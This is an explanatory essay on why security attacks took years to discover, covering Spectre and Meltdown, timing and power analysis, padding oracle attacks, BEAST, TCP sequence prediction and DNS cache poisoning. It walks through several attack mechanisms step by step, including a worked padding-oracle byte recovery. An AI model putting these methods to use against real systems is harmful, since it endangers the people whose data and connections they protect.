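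Itanium, however, handled speculation differently from the Pentium line. The compiler decided which reads to perform early and marked them with special instructions, and the program could check whether an early read had failed. This speculation was part of the published instruction set, so it was visible to software by design. The discoverers' website lists Itanium among the exceptions to Meltdown. Wang and Lee also relied on a cooperating sender. They had no way to make a victim's program speculate wrongly or to read data that nobody had chosen to send.

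The next steps came from attempts to locate the kernel in memory. Many attacks on software bugs require the address of particular kernel data, so operating systems began to place the kernel at a random location each time the machine started, a defence called kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). In 2013, Hund, Willems and Holz published timing attacks that let an ordinary program discover this location through the processor. The attacks did not reveal the contents of protected kernel memory.

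Yarom and Falkner published the Flush+Reload attack in 2014. According to Lipp and colleagues, it can monitor a single cache line and is the most accurate known cache side channel. By itself, it records only what a victim reads during normal execution, as Percival's spy process did. Yarom later coauthored both the Spectre and Meltdown papers.

Several groups broke KASLR again in 2016, and Meltdown later used two of their techniques. One group found that instructions for loading data into the cache in advance sometimes worked on kernel addresses that the program had no right to access. Lipp and colleagues later used this to speed up Meltdown on some machines. Another group used TSX to suppress the exceptions caused by accessing kernel addresses. Researchers were also learning how branch predictors worked. In an analysis cited by Kocher and colleagues, Evtyushkin and colleagues concluded that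 an Intel predictor used only the lowest 30 bits of a branch's address. In December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors offered no effective way to clear the branch predictor's state, so traces of one program's branches could remain when another program ran.

By the end of 2016, researchers could locate the kernel, touch its addresses without crashing and read the cache line by line, but they had not published a demonstration that transient instructions could use the forbidden data itself. In July 2017, the Danish security researcher Anders Fogh described on his blog how this might be done. An attacker would read kernel data speculatively, make a further instruction depend on the value, and look for the trace in the cache. Fogh reported that his own attempt had failed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, had already reported working attacks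 privately to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, and other groups reached the same results independently.

A defence against Meltdown was also public before the attack was. Gruss and colleagues had designed KAISER to stop the attacks on KASLR by removing nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space. Lipp and colleagues found that it also blocked Meltdown, which its designers had not intended. It does not protect against Spectre.

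### Which text was the first hint?

The table shows the time from the Pentium Pro's launch in November 1995 to each candidate, and from each candidate to the publication of the attacks in January 2018. Figures are rounded.

| Candidate for first hint | Lag from the Pentium Pro | Further time to the published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wray, May 1991 | None: 4½ years before launch | 26½ years |
| Sibert and colleagues, May 1995 | None: 6 months before launch | 22½ years |
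| Percival, 2005 | 9 to 10 years | 12 to 13 years |
| Wang and Lee, 2006 | About 11 years | About 11 years |
| Hund and colleagues, 2013 | 17 to 18 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Attacks on KASLR, 2016 | About 21 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Fogh's blog post, July 2017 | 21 years and 8 months | 5 months |

The 1995 paper by Sibert and colleagues has a weak claim to being a hint of these attacks. It describes how a secret leaves the processor through the cache, but the attacks could use another channel instead. A hint should also connect the weakness to the feature that enables it, and the paper discusses caches without mentioning speculation. Someone who followed its advice in full might have separated the caches of different programs. That would have blocked some forms of Spectre, but not Meltdown as Lipp and colleagues describe it, in which the attacker can send and receive the secret within a single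 program.

The 2006 paper is a better candidate for the first hint because it connects speculation with a leak. A processor designer who read it could reasonably have asked whether hidden speculation leaked too. If a first hint only has to name the feature and one of its dangers, the paper qualifies and the lag is about 11 years. If it must also include the fact that a processor can speculatively use data the attacker has no right to see, the first hint is Fogh's post and the lag is almost 22 years. The second standard is closer to the weakness that mattered, because preventing cooperating programs from communicating would not have required distrusting the processor's protection of memory.

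### Why it took so long

Fogh, who became a coauthor of the final Meltdown paper, gave his own explanation in a 2018 interview, *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw*. His first reason is that processors are black boxes. A researcher reads the documentation, forms a theory of what happens inside, writes a program to test it, and usually has to start again. Fogh doubts that anybody understands everything inside a modern processor, which has about five billion transistors. Lipp and colleagues also note that makers leave most of the microarchitecture undocumented, and MIT's *Lecture 23* (2025), from an operating systems course, describes it as "largely hidden from view".

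Secrecy explains Meltdown better than Spectre. Outsiders could not look up when an Intel processor acts on a failed permission check. But Spectre variant 1 requires knowing only that predictors learn from past branches and that caches keep what they load, and both facts were in textbooks. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the manufacturers, who had the designs, did not publish a warning. Fogh guesses that the attacks took them by surprise. Secrecy can explain the date of discovery only if processors became easier to understand around 2016, which they did to some extent, because outsiders were then working out the predictors by experiment.

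Fogh's second reason is that software was easier to attack. Around 2000, he recalls, it was a running joke that finding certain common string operations in a program meant finding an exploit. Researchers could take a program apart and inspect it, so few had reason to spend months on a processor. As software became harder to break, some of them looked elsewhere. Sibert and colleagues had complained in 1995 that hardware protection received far less scrutiny than software. They repeated the complaint in a journal article, *An analysis of the Intel 80×86 security architecture and implementations* (1996), published within six months of the Pentium Pro's release.

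This explanation fits the dates best. Only a few precursors appeared before 2013, and then several appeared within four years. That pattern is weak evidence on its own, because people chose these papers with hindsight. The history of KASLR is stronger evidence. Operating system developers adopted it to make software bugs harder to exploit. Attackers then needed to find the kernel's address, researchers tried to infer it from the processor's timing, and this work produced techniques that Meltdown uses. Percival's attack fits less well, since it came when software was still fairly easy to break, but it belongs to a line of research on stealing cryptographic keys. Fogh also says that most bounties for reporting flaws paid about 1,000 dollars, too little to live on. Low pay may have kept researchers away, but he describes it as still low in 2018, so it can't explain why the discovery came in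 2017.

A third reason is that a maker who tested processors against the specification would have found nothing wrong. The architecture defines what should be visible to a program, and by that definition discarded work has no effect. In slides for a talk on Spectre, Kocher asked whether it was a bug and noted that everything complied with the architecture's specifications: the predictor learned from history, the processor unwound its speculation correctly, and the victim had permission to read the data. Intel (2018) similarly stated that susceptibility did not imply that a processor was working outside its intended functional specification.

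Specialists had long known that the specification left out timing. Fogh dates the first side channel he knows of to 1973, and Sibert and colleagues warned about caches before the Pentium Pro existed. But the narrower belief that a processor's memory protection still held for work it was going to discard survived until 2017. This belief can explain why nobody published the combination for 12 years after Percival, even though the timing methods and the processors were both available. The 2016 attacks on KASLR gave researchers a concrete reason to doubt it, because a processor that sometimes loaded forbidden addresses into its cache might also be using the data stored at those addresses.

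## Timing attacks and padding oracles in cryptography

Secrecy explains part of the delay in finding Meltdown, since outsiders could not read Intel's designs. Cryptography had similar delays even though its most important algorithms have been public from the start. Diffie and Hellman published their method for agreeing on a secret key in November 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published RSA encryption in 1978. Mathematicians spent the next two decades looking for weaknesses in the formulas, but for nearly all of that time nobody published a way to recover the keys by watching the programs that did the calculations.

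### Timing attacks

In both Diffie-Hellman and RSA, the computer takes a number *y* from a message, raises it to a secret power *x*, divides by a large public number *n* and keeps the remainder. Because *x* is hundreds of bits long, multiplying *y* by itself *x* times would take far too long. Programs instead use a shortcut called square-and-multiply, which goes through the bits of *x* one at a time. For every bit, the program squares its running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by *y*. With a secret exponent of 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result goes from *y* to *y*³, then *y*⁶, then *y*¹³. The third bit is 0, so the program skips a multiplication and finishes slightly sooner.

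The total time therefore indicates roughly how many 1s the key contains, but not where they are. But in December 1995, a month after Intel launched the Pentium Pro, Kocher (1995) told the cypherpunks mailing list in *Announce* that timing could reveal entire secret keys.

Kocher published the full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, in 1996. The attack uses the fact that a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. The attacker records how long the victim takes to process many known values of *y*. An attacker who has already worked out the first few bits of the key can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point for each *y*, guess the next bit, and predict how long the next step would take. Subtracting the predicted times from the measured totals makes the totals vary less if the guess is right. A wrong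 guess makes them vary more, because the victim never did the predicted multiplication.

If the calculation has *w* steps and each contributes a variance of *V*, then after *b* guesses the remaining variance is (*w* − *b*)*V* if all were correct and (*w* − *b* + 2)*V* if only the latest was wrong. For the first guess in a calculation of 127 steps, the attacker has to tell 126*V* from 128*V*, which takes many measurements because the difference is small.

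Kocher tested the attack on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120-megahertz Pentium. A full exponentiation took 0.42 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. His formula predicted that with 250 timings the correct guess would beat an incorrect one 84 per cent of the time, and in 2,450 trials it did so 88.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who gets a bit wrong can detect the mistake and go back, because the simulation no longer resembles the victim's calculation and none of the later guesses fit.

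Kocher's test used accurate timings from a single machine, and he described his attacks on the DSS signature standard and on a common faster form of RSA as still theoretical. The test is still good evidence that ordinary code leaked its key. The lag from the publication of Diffie-Hellman is 19 years, which overstates how long products were exposed, since few people ran such programs in 1976. The version of RSAREF that Kocher attacked dates from 1994, but older programs that used the same shortcut were probably vulnerable too.

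The obvious fixes do little. If the program always performs the optional multiplication, the times of the squarings still vary with the key. Random delays only force the attacker to collect more samples. Kocher estimated that noise a hundred times larger raises the number of measurements ten-thousandfold, from 1,000 to 10 million in his example. He recommended blinding, in which the program multiplies the message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker doesn't know the input and can't simulate the calculation. Kocher adapted the technique from Chaum's 1983 work on blind signatures, so the main idea behind the remedy was in print twelve years before the attack.

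Covert timing channels such as Wray's were already known, but they needed two programs to cooperate. Kocher showed that a program not designed to leak information could still reveal its whole key through normal variations in its running time.

Kocher also named power consumption and cache hits as possible leaks, and Percival later exploited cache hits. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published power analysis, which works on devices such as smart cards. A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the operation and the data. In the simple form, the attacker records the current during one calculation and reads the squarings and multiplications off the trace. The differential form handles noisier signals. The attacker guesses a few key bits, uses the guess to sort thousands of traces into two groups, and compares the averages. Only a correct guess produces a clear difference.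 The technique works on DES, which the US government had standardised in January 1977, 22 years before power analysis was published.

### One byte through a padding oracle

A padding oracle attack depends on how programs encrypt messages of different lengths. The attacker usually doesn't need to measure time, because an error message from the victim's computer leaks the information.

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size, 16 bytes in the case of AES, the current standard. For longer messages, many protocols used cipher block chaining (CBC), in which the sender XORs each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same number restores the original, so the receiver recovers the text by decrypting each block with the key and XORing the result with the previous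 encrypted block.

Messages seldom fill the last block exactly, so the sender pads them. If five bytes are missing, the sender adds five bytes, each with the value 5. The receiver checks this padding after decryption and rejects the message if it is malformed. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that anyone who can tell whether the check succeeded can decrypt messages without the key.

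Suppose the attacker has intercepted a message and wants the last byte of one block. The byte is the letter "e", which computers store as 101. The attacker can see that the last byte of the previous encrypted block is 58.

1. When the receiver decrypts the target block with the key, the last byte first comes out as an intermediate value, hidden from the attacker. It is 95, because 95 XOR 58 is 101.
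2. The attacker sends the receiver an invented block followed by the target block. The receiver XORs the intermediate value with the last byte of the invented block, so the attacker can now alter the text that the receiver sees.
3. The attacker tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as the last byte of the invented block. The receiver rejects the padding each time until the attacker reaches 94. Now the text ends in 95 XOR 94, which is 1, a valid padding of one byte.
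4. The attacker calculates 94 XOR 1 to get the intermediate value, 95, and then 95 XOR 58 to get 101, the letter "e".

Occasionally the receiver accepts a guess because the text happens to end in a longer valid padding, which the attacker can detect by changing a neighbouring byte and trying again. For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of the invented block to 93, so that the text ends in 2, and varies the block's second-last byte until the text's second-last byte is also 2. Each byte takes at most 256 guesses and about 128 on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000, however strong the cipher is.

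A protocol's vulnerability depended on details that its designers had treated as routine. TLS, the successor to SSL, encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In TLS 1.0, a padding error ended the session, so the attacker had only one guess before the keys changed. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent padding errors unencrypted and kept the session open, so an attacker could read them and keep guessing. SSH2, used for logging in to remote computers, had an optional message authentication code, a keyed checksum that exposes tampering. With this turned on, SSH2 was safe because the receiver verified the checksum before checking the padding.

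Vaudenay's attack also worked on a modified version of CBC that Bellare and colleagues had proposed and proved secure against an attacker who could choose messages for encryption. With one natural choice of components, the attack even recovered part of the secret key. Vaudenay pointed out that this did not contradict the proof, because its model gave the attacker no way to learn whether the padding was valid.

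Black and Urtubia soon extended Vaudenay's idea in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002) and argued for authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with protection against tampering. By February 2003, OpenSSL's developers had issued an advisory about timing attacks on CBC encryption in TLS.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

In 1998, four years before Vaudenay applied padding oracles to CBC, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* described a padding oracle attack on RSA as websites used it. The attack targeted PKCS #1 version 1.5, a format from November 1993 that requires each message to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and then the data.

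RSA lets an attacker multiply a hidden message by any chosen number *s* without decrypting it. The attacker does this to an intercepted message and sends the result to the server, which usually reports a format error. If it doesn't, the attacker knows that the multiplied message begins with 0 and 2, which confines its value to a narrow range and rules out most possibilities for the original. The attacker then tries other values of *s* until only one possibility remains. Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million messages, and nearly all of them go into finding the first three that the server accepts. After that, each halving of the range takes about eleven attempts. In his tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million messages.

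He ran the attack against his own server program rather than a commercial product. But Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers for him, and two of them leaked the information the attack needs.

The theory needed for this attack was older than the format. Researchers had known since 1982, 11 years before the format, that an attacker who could obtain decryptions of chosen messages could break plain RSA. Other work in the 1980s showed that one particular bit of each decryption was enough. According to Bleichenbacher, people often dismissed such attacks as theoretical because they assumed the attacker would need a machine that returned complete decryptions. The attack needed only error messages, which reveal far less. It came less than five years after the format.

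### How long a known attack survives

The discovery lag ended in 1998, but the attack kept working. In *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young explain that the designers of TLS kept the vulnerable format and added countermeasures. When researchers found these incomplete, the designers added more complicated ones. In 2003 three Czech cryptographers published an extension of the attack that exploited how servers handled a version number inside the message. Certicom's *New Attack on RSA-based SSL/TLS Protocol* reports that two-thirds of the randomly chosen servers they tested were vulnerable.

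In 2017 Böck and colleagues tried slight variations of the original attack, watching for timeouts, dropped connections and duplicated errors as well as different error messages. They found vulnerable servers at 27 of the 100 most popular web domains and signed a test message with Facebook's private key. They described the research as very straightforward and said the problem had been "hiding in plain sight". Apparently neither the vendors nor other researchers had checked the vulnerable products for this famous 19-year-old attack.

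Timing differences then made the attack possible again. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* describes work published in 2023 by Hubert Kario, who measured how long servers took to handle malformed messages. The page lists more than thirty affected libraries and programs, with fixes to Java as late as April 2025, and only two implementations that passed the timing tests. Kario attributes the findings to thorough testing rather than a new technique. Earlier testers had used statistical methods that wrongly assumed the measurements were independent, and had concluded that differences of a few hundred nanoseconds were harmless. The TLS 1.2 specification had similarly acknowledged a small timing leak in its CBC mode but called it "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), a paper on a timing attack against that mode, observed that attacks had largely driven changes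 to this part of TLS.

So products remained vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack for at least 27 years after he published it, more than five times the discovery lag. The delay before discovery and the exposure after it have different causes and need different remedies. Server owners could not have ordered a test for the attack until 1998, and even then they may have relied on a certificate instead. According to Red Hat, the US government's FIPS certification for cryptographic products requires protection against side channels only at its highest level.

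### Designs that came after the attack

Knowing about an attack class sometimes helped the designers of later systems. TLS 1.3, for example, removed RSA encryption and CBC altogether. Version 2 of PKCS #1, whose new padding was meant to stop Bleichenbacher's attack, had a more mixed result. Bleichenbacher recommended it in 1998, and by 2002 Vaudenay had cited a similar attack on it by James Manger. The mathematics of the new padding was sound, but a program could still reveal at which step decryption had failed. The lag was about three years instead of nearly five. One pair of cases is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that researchers find an attack sooner in a new design when they already know its class.

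The designers of JSON Web Tokens, a format that websites use to pass login details, included the 1993 padding even though its weakness had long been public. The attack predated the format, so there was no discovery lag. Red Hat attributes such choices to a preference for compatibility with older software. WebCrypto, the standard for cryptography in web browsers, left the padding out. Firefox's version was still vulnerable to the Marvin attack because the leak was in the library that did the arithmetic on large numbers.

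### BEAST

The weakness behind BEAST, a 2011 attack on SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, was public for years before anyone exploited it. CBC encryption combines each block of a message with the previous encrypted block, so the first block needs a starting value. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the preceding message, which an eavesdropper has already seen. Phillip Rogaway had warned against predictable starting values in 1995, the year before SSL 3.0. CERT Coordination Center's *SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 allow chosen plaintext attack in CBC modes* (2011) credits Wei Dai and Bodo Möller with identifying the flaw in SSL and TLS, and gives 8 February 2002 as the date it became public.

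Dai's method tests a guess about an earlier plaintext block. The attacker XORs the guess with the encrypted block that preceded the original and with the starting value for the next encryption, then gets the victim's computer to encrypt the result. The starting value cancels out during encryption, so if the guess is right, the cipher receives the same input as before and produces the same encrypted block. But guessing a whole 16-byte block is infeasible unless the attacker already knows most of it.

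Bard (2004), in *The Vulnerability of SSL to Chosen Plaintext Attack*, argued that a malicious browser plug-in could carry out the attack, and proposed changes to the standard. TLS 1.1 corrected the flaw in 2006. Duong and Rizzo (2011), in *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas*, solved the guessing problem. A hostile web page makes the victim's browser send requests to, say, a bank, and the attacker chooses the length of the web address in each request so that a block contains known characters and one unknown byte of the login cookie. The attacker finds that byte in 128 guesses on average, then shifts the text by one position to find the next.

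Duong and Rizzo had independently rediscovered much of the idea before they found Bard's papers. They thought people had ignored those warnings because the papers contained no practical exploit. ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), by a Chrome developer, agrees that people had believed the attacks to be largely theoretical, but it also gives a more practical reason, which is that the available workaround broke connections to faulty servers. Chrome's developers tried it again after Duong and Rizzo contacted them, but had to withdraw it because it still broke those connections. Common software libraries had not adopted TLS 1.1 five years after its publication, and even if they had, an attacker could have forced browsers back to SSL 3.0. Some operators had nevertheless acted on the warnings. Google, for example, had long configured its servers to prefer a cipher that does not use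 CBC, partly because of CBC's history.

Bellare and colleagues had proved CBC secure, but their proof again covered a different situation, in which the attacker chooses each whole message before seeing any of it encrypted. Joux, Martinet and Valette later showed that the guarantee fails if the attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous one encrypted, as the hostile web page in BEAST can.

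The first two lags below start when an algorithm was published, and the other three when a format or protocol appeared, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

| Attack class | Enabling feature and start date | First public attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attack on public-key encryption | Calculation whose duration depends on the key: Diffie-Hellman, 1976 | Kocher, 1995 | 19 years |
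| Power analysis | Chips whose current depends on the data: DES standard, 1977 | Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999 | About 22 years |
| RSA padding oracle | Checkable message format: PKCS #1 version 1.5, 1993 | Bleichenbacher, 1998 | Under 5 years |
| CBC padding oracle | Padding that the receiver checks: SSL 3.0 (1996) or TLS 1.0 (1999) | Vaudenay, 2002 | 3 to 6 years |
| BEAST | Predictable starting values: SSL 3.0, 1996 | Duong and Rizzo, 2011 | About 15 years, the last 9½ of them after public disclosure |

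## TCP sequence prediction and DNS cache poisoning

Like the flaw behind BEAST, the weaknesses that allow TCP sequence prediction and DNS cache poisoning were public for years before most products changed. Researchers described both within about six years of the specifications, which is quick compared with Spectre or timing attacks. The main fix took another 11 years for one and 19 for the other.

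### How to forge a connection

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, each labelled with the numerical addresses (IP addresses) of its sender and its destination. The sending computer fills in both, and the network often does not check the first, so a packet can claim to come from somewhere else. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), specified in September 1981, turns packets into a reliable connection by numbering the data. The numbering starts from a value that each side chooses, called the initial sequence number. The two sides exchange these values in a handshake:

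1. The client sends its initial number to the server.
2. The server acknowledges it and sends its own initial number.
3. The client acknowledges the server's number, and data can flow.

The TCP handshake gives some accidental protection against forgery. If an attacker opens a connection using another machine's address, the server sends its initial sequence number to that machine. The attacker never sees the number, and so can complete the third step of the handshake only by guessing it.

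*A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985), a Bell Labs report, explained how to guess the initial sequence number of a TCP connection on 4.2BSD, a version of Unix released in 1983. The system kept one counter for all connections and added 128 to it every second and 64 after each new connection. An attacker who opened an ordinary connection and received the number 1,000,000, for example, could expect the next connection to get 1,000,064.

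A forged connection was useful to an attacker because 4.2BSD allowed administrators to list other machines as "trusted". Users on a trusted machine could run commands on the server without a password, and the server identified that machine only by its IP address. An attacker could therefore open a connection using the trusted machine's address, acknowledge the server's predicted sequence number and send a command. The command ran even though its output went to the trusted machine.

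The trusted machine could still stop the attack. When it received a reply to a connection it had never opened, it would normally send the server a message cancelling the connection. Morris prevented this by sending connection requests to one of the machine's ports (numbered entry points for particular services) until the queue there was full and the machine ignored further packets. He reported that the scheme worked "fairly reliably".

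If Morris's report counts as a working attack, the discovery lag is about two years from the release of 4.2BSD, or three and a half from the TCP specification. The 4.2BSD release is the fairer starting point, because trusting addresses was Berkeley's idea and not part of the standard. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, a 2004 commentary on his own early work, Steven Bellovin of AT&T attributed the flaw to the assumption that sequence numbers had security properties. TCP's designers had never promised any, but Berkeley's programmers relied on them.

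### From the 1985 report to the 1994 intrusion

Bellovin brought the attack to a wider audience in April 1989 with *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, which also explained why following TCP's specification more closely would not help. The specification called for a counter that advanced about 250,000 times a second, far faster than Berkeley's, but an attacker could still read it with one connection and estimate how far it would move before the forged packet arrived. If the attacker could predict the travel time to within 10 milliseconds, only 2,500 values were possible. At five seconds per attempt, Bellovin expected a reasonable chance of success after about two hours and near-certainty within a day.

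He suggested generating the numbers with a cipher instead. Few others paid attention to the attack, and he later heard that analysts working on classified systems had examined it and judged it infeasible.

On Christmas Day 1994, an intruder used TCP sequence prediction against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert. Bellovin identifies the intruder as Kevin Mitnick. *Sequence Number Attacks* describes this as the first known use of the technique and reports that Shimomura, unlike most network owners, recorded his incoming traffic and sent the logs to another site. Earlier victims without such logs might not have known how an intruder got in, so the lack of known attacks in the previous ten years is weak evidence that none occurred.

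The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 23 January 1995. In *I would suggest*, Metzger (1995) told readers of a security mailing list that morning to look up Bellovin's "classic paper", which was almost six years old. The next day, in *More on the new CERT advisory*, Bellovin (1995) explained that the attack in the CERT advisory was the one Morris had described in 1985.

*Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks* (Bellovin, May 1996) described a fix that did not require changing the protocol. The server combines the addresses and ports of both ends with a secret, applies a cryptographic hash, and adds the result to its counter. The hash output looks random to anyone without the secret. Each pair of endpoints then has its own series of sequence numbers, so an attacker's own connection reveals nothing useful about the numbers used for the trusted machine.

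Many vendors chose a simpler method and increased the counter by a random amount each time. In 2001 Tim Newsham of the security company Guardent pointed out that the sum of many random steps tends to stay close to its average, so the range of likely values is much smaller than it looks. CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that one or two samples could be enough for a practical attack. A March 2001 column in Network World criticized vendors for not adding Bellovin's further protections when they tried to fix the flaw after the 1994 attack. One reason they had not was speed, because Bellovin had assumed that a little extra calculation per connection would not matter, and this was no longer true for very large web servers.

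A TCP packet can carry an instruction to end a connection. In 2004, a researcher named Watson observed that receivers obeyed this instruction if the packet's sequence number fell anywhere within the range of data they were ready to accept, which allowed another form of guessing. With 2³² possible numbers and a range of 2¹⁵ bytes, an attacker needs at most 2¹⁷ attempts, or about 131,000. This is practical against the long-lived connections that internet providers use to tell each other where to send traffic.

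Bellovin's 1996 document was only advice. The IETF, which writes internet standards, published a standards-track version in February 2012, 27 years after Morris's report.

### How a resolver accepts a false address

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into IP addresses. Its first specifications date from 1983 and were revised in 1987. A user's computer normally sends its query to a resolver, often one run by the user's internet provider. The resolver asks the servers responsible for the domain, passes on the answer and keeps a copy in its cache for a period set by the domain's owner. If an attacker gets a false address into this cache, anyone who looks up that name through the resolver is sent to the attacker's machine until the entry expires.

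Each DNS query carries a 16-bit identifier, which the reply must repeat. The resolver accepts the first reply that has the right identifier and arrives at the port from which the query left, so an attacker succeeds if a matching forgery arrives before the genuine answer. Bellovin's 1989 paper briefly discusses forging DNS replies and mentions that some resolvers always started their identifiers at zero, which made them easy to guess. The passage connects the weakness with the design feature that causes it, so it qualifies as a first hint, five to six years after the specifications.

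A second method needed no guessing. *DNS and BIND Security Issues* (Vixie, 1995) described how BIND, the DNS software Vixie maintained, used to store everything in a reply, even data unrelated to the question. A server that was asked about one domain could add a false address for another, and BIND would keep it. Older versions did not even check that the name in the answer matched the name in the query.

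### The paper Bellovin withheld

Bellovin knew of a way to use DNS for break-ins long before he published it. Berkeley's remote login programs looked up the name belonging to a caller's IP address and compared it with a list of trusted names. But the owner of a block of addresses ran the server that answered these lookups, so he could reply with the name of a trusted machine. Berkeley's programmers responded by also looking up the returned name and checking that it led back to the caller's address. An attacker could defeat this check by first planting a matching false address in the victim's cache.

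Bellovin described these attacks in a paper that he withheld because he feared criminals would use it. The Internet Society's *DNSSEC History Project* dates the paper to 1993, Bell Labs' own record to 1 January 1991, and Linux Journal to 1990. The 1993 date can't be right for the first version. Spafford (1997), in *Re: SNI-12: BIND Vulnerabilities and Solutions*, recalled that his student Christoph Schuba had drawn on the paper in a master's thesis completed in 1992. Spafford also dated the paper to 1990.

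*Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* stayed secret for about five years. According to the Internet Society, Bellovin found a copy in early 1995 on the public file server of a convicted computer criminal. Keeping the paper secret no longer served a purpose, and it was published that June.

Meanwhile, other people had been working out the problem. In July 1994 a participant in a mailing-list argument complained that "security through obscurity" was keeping users uninformed about a hole that crackers were already exploiting (quoted in Barr, 1994, *Re: yes, there's another hole in BIND*). Vixie wrote in 1995 that he and his colleagues had learned of the weaknesses partly by studying successful attacks. They had seen intruders redirect login sessions, email and other DNS queries. In one typical attack, a forged answer sent a user to a machine that displayed the familiar greeting,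 recorded her password and dropped the connection. When she tried again, she reached the real machine and forgot about the failed login.

Spafford's experience suggests that vendors did not do enough to repair their products to make secrecy worthwhile. He and Schuba sent the thesis to CERT, Sun, DEC and several other organisations in 1992 and delayed publication for a year so that the recipients could fix their code. In April 1997 he was still seeing the same problems.

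### The arithmetic of poisoning

A 16-bit DNS query identifier has 65,536 possible values. If the identifier is random and an attacker gets *n* forged replies with different identifiers to the resolver before the genuine answer, the chance that one of them matches is *n*/65,536. With 100 forgeries per attempt, the chance is about 0.15 per cent, and the attacker needs about 655 attempts on average.

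Caching used to limit how often those races could happen. If the attacker lost, the resolver stored the genuine address and did not ask again until that address expired. If the address was stored for a day, 655 races would take almost 22 months. DNS's designers introduced caching to reduce traffic, but it had also become an important protection against forgery.

Attackers could sometimes improve their odds within a race because some resolvers sent a separate query for each of several identical questions. A forgery then had to match only one of many identifiers. This is called a birthday attack, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. With 300 queries outstanding and 300 forged replies, there are 90,000 possible pairs and about a 75 per cent chance of at least one match. Vendors who knew of this problem could prevent it by making their resolvers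 send only one query at a time for each question.

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way for attackers to make as many attempts as they like to forge a DNS reply. The attacker asks the resolver for names that do not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. None of them is in the cache, so each query starts a new race between the forged reply and the real one. The forged reply refers the resolver to a supposed name server for example.com, at an address the attacker controls. Because the referral concerns the same domain as the query, it passes the checks that BIND's developers had added against unrelated data. After one success, the attacker can answer the resolver's queries about the whole domain.

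At ten races a second, 655 races take just over a minute. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers could now reliably poison a domain of their choice on most current software.

The remedy was to send each query from a random port. Many resolvers had used a single port for all their queries, so an attacker could discover it once and then only had to guess the identifier. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) estimated that random ports added about 16 bits to the search. Without the lowest 1,024 ports, which are often reserved, about 64,500 remain, giving 4.2 billion combinations of port and identifier. The attack that took a minute would then take about seven weeks of continuous flooding at 1,000 forged packets a second, which is possible in principle but easy to notice.

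### The problem returns

This defence works only if the ports and identifiers are unpredictable. According to CERT/CC, Amit Klein found predictable identifiers in several products, including BIND, in 2007, a year before Kaminsky's discovery. In October 2025 Klein and Omer Ben Simhon reported that BIND's random number generator was too weak. ISC, which maintains BIND, acknowledged in its advisory *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) that in some circumstances an attacker could predict both the source port and the identifier. ISC knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

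The method that needs no guessing also resurfaced. On the same day, ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) announced that BIND was "too lenient" in accepting records from answers. This was much the same fault that Vixie had tried to remove 30 years earlier. A week later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that a demonstration of the attack was publicly available.

Unbound, a separate DNS program, had a related flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-11411* (2025) explains that an attacker could add records to an otherwise ordinary reply and so change which servers Unbound consulted for a domain. Unbound's developers released a fix on 22 October. According to MITRE's record of the flaw, a researcher reported on 7 November that the fix was incomplete, and the developers released further fixes on 26 November. These flaws all belonged to an attack class that specialist developers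 had known about for decades, yet even their software was still vulnerable to it.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

| | TCP sequence prediction | DNS cache poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| First specification | September 1981 | 1983 |
| First written warning | February 1985 | April 1989 |
| First known malicious use | December 1994 | 1995 at the latest |
| Main repair that kept the protocol | Per-connection numbers, May 1996 | Random source ports, July 2008 |
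| Specification to warning | 3½ years | 5 to 6 years |
| Warning to repair | 11 years | 19 years |

The table's fourth row gives the date the TCP repair was published and the date of the coordinated DNS patch release. Many products received the TCP repair later or not at all.

Both protocols were designed when the people who ran networked computers mostly trusted each other. The Internet Society describes DNS's initial lack of security as normal for protocols of the early 1980s. That trust can explain the original designs, but not the inaction after 1989. Bellovin explicitly assumed that the attacker controlled a machine on the internet, and he published his paper five months after the Morris worm.

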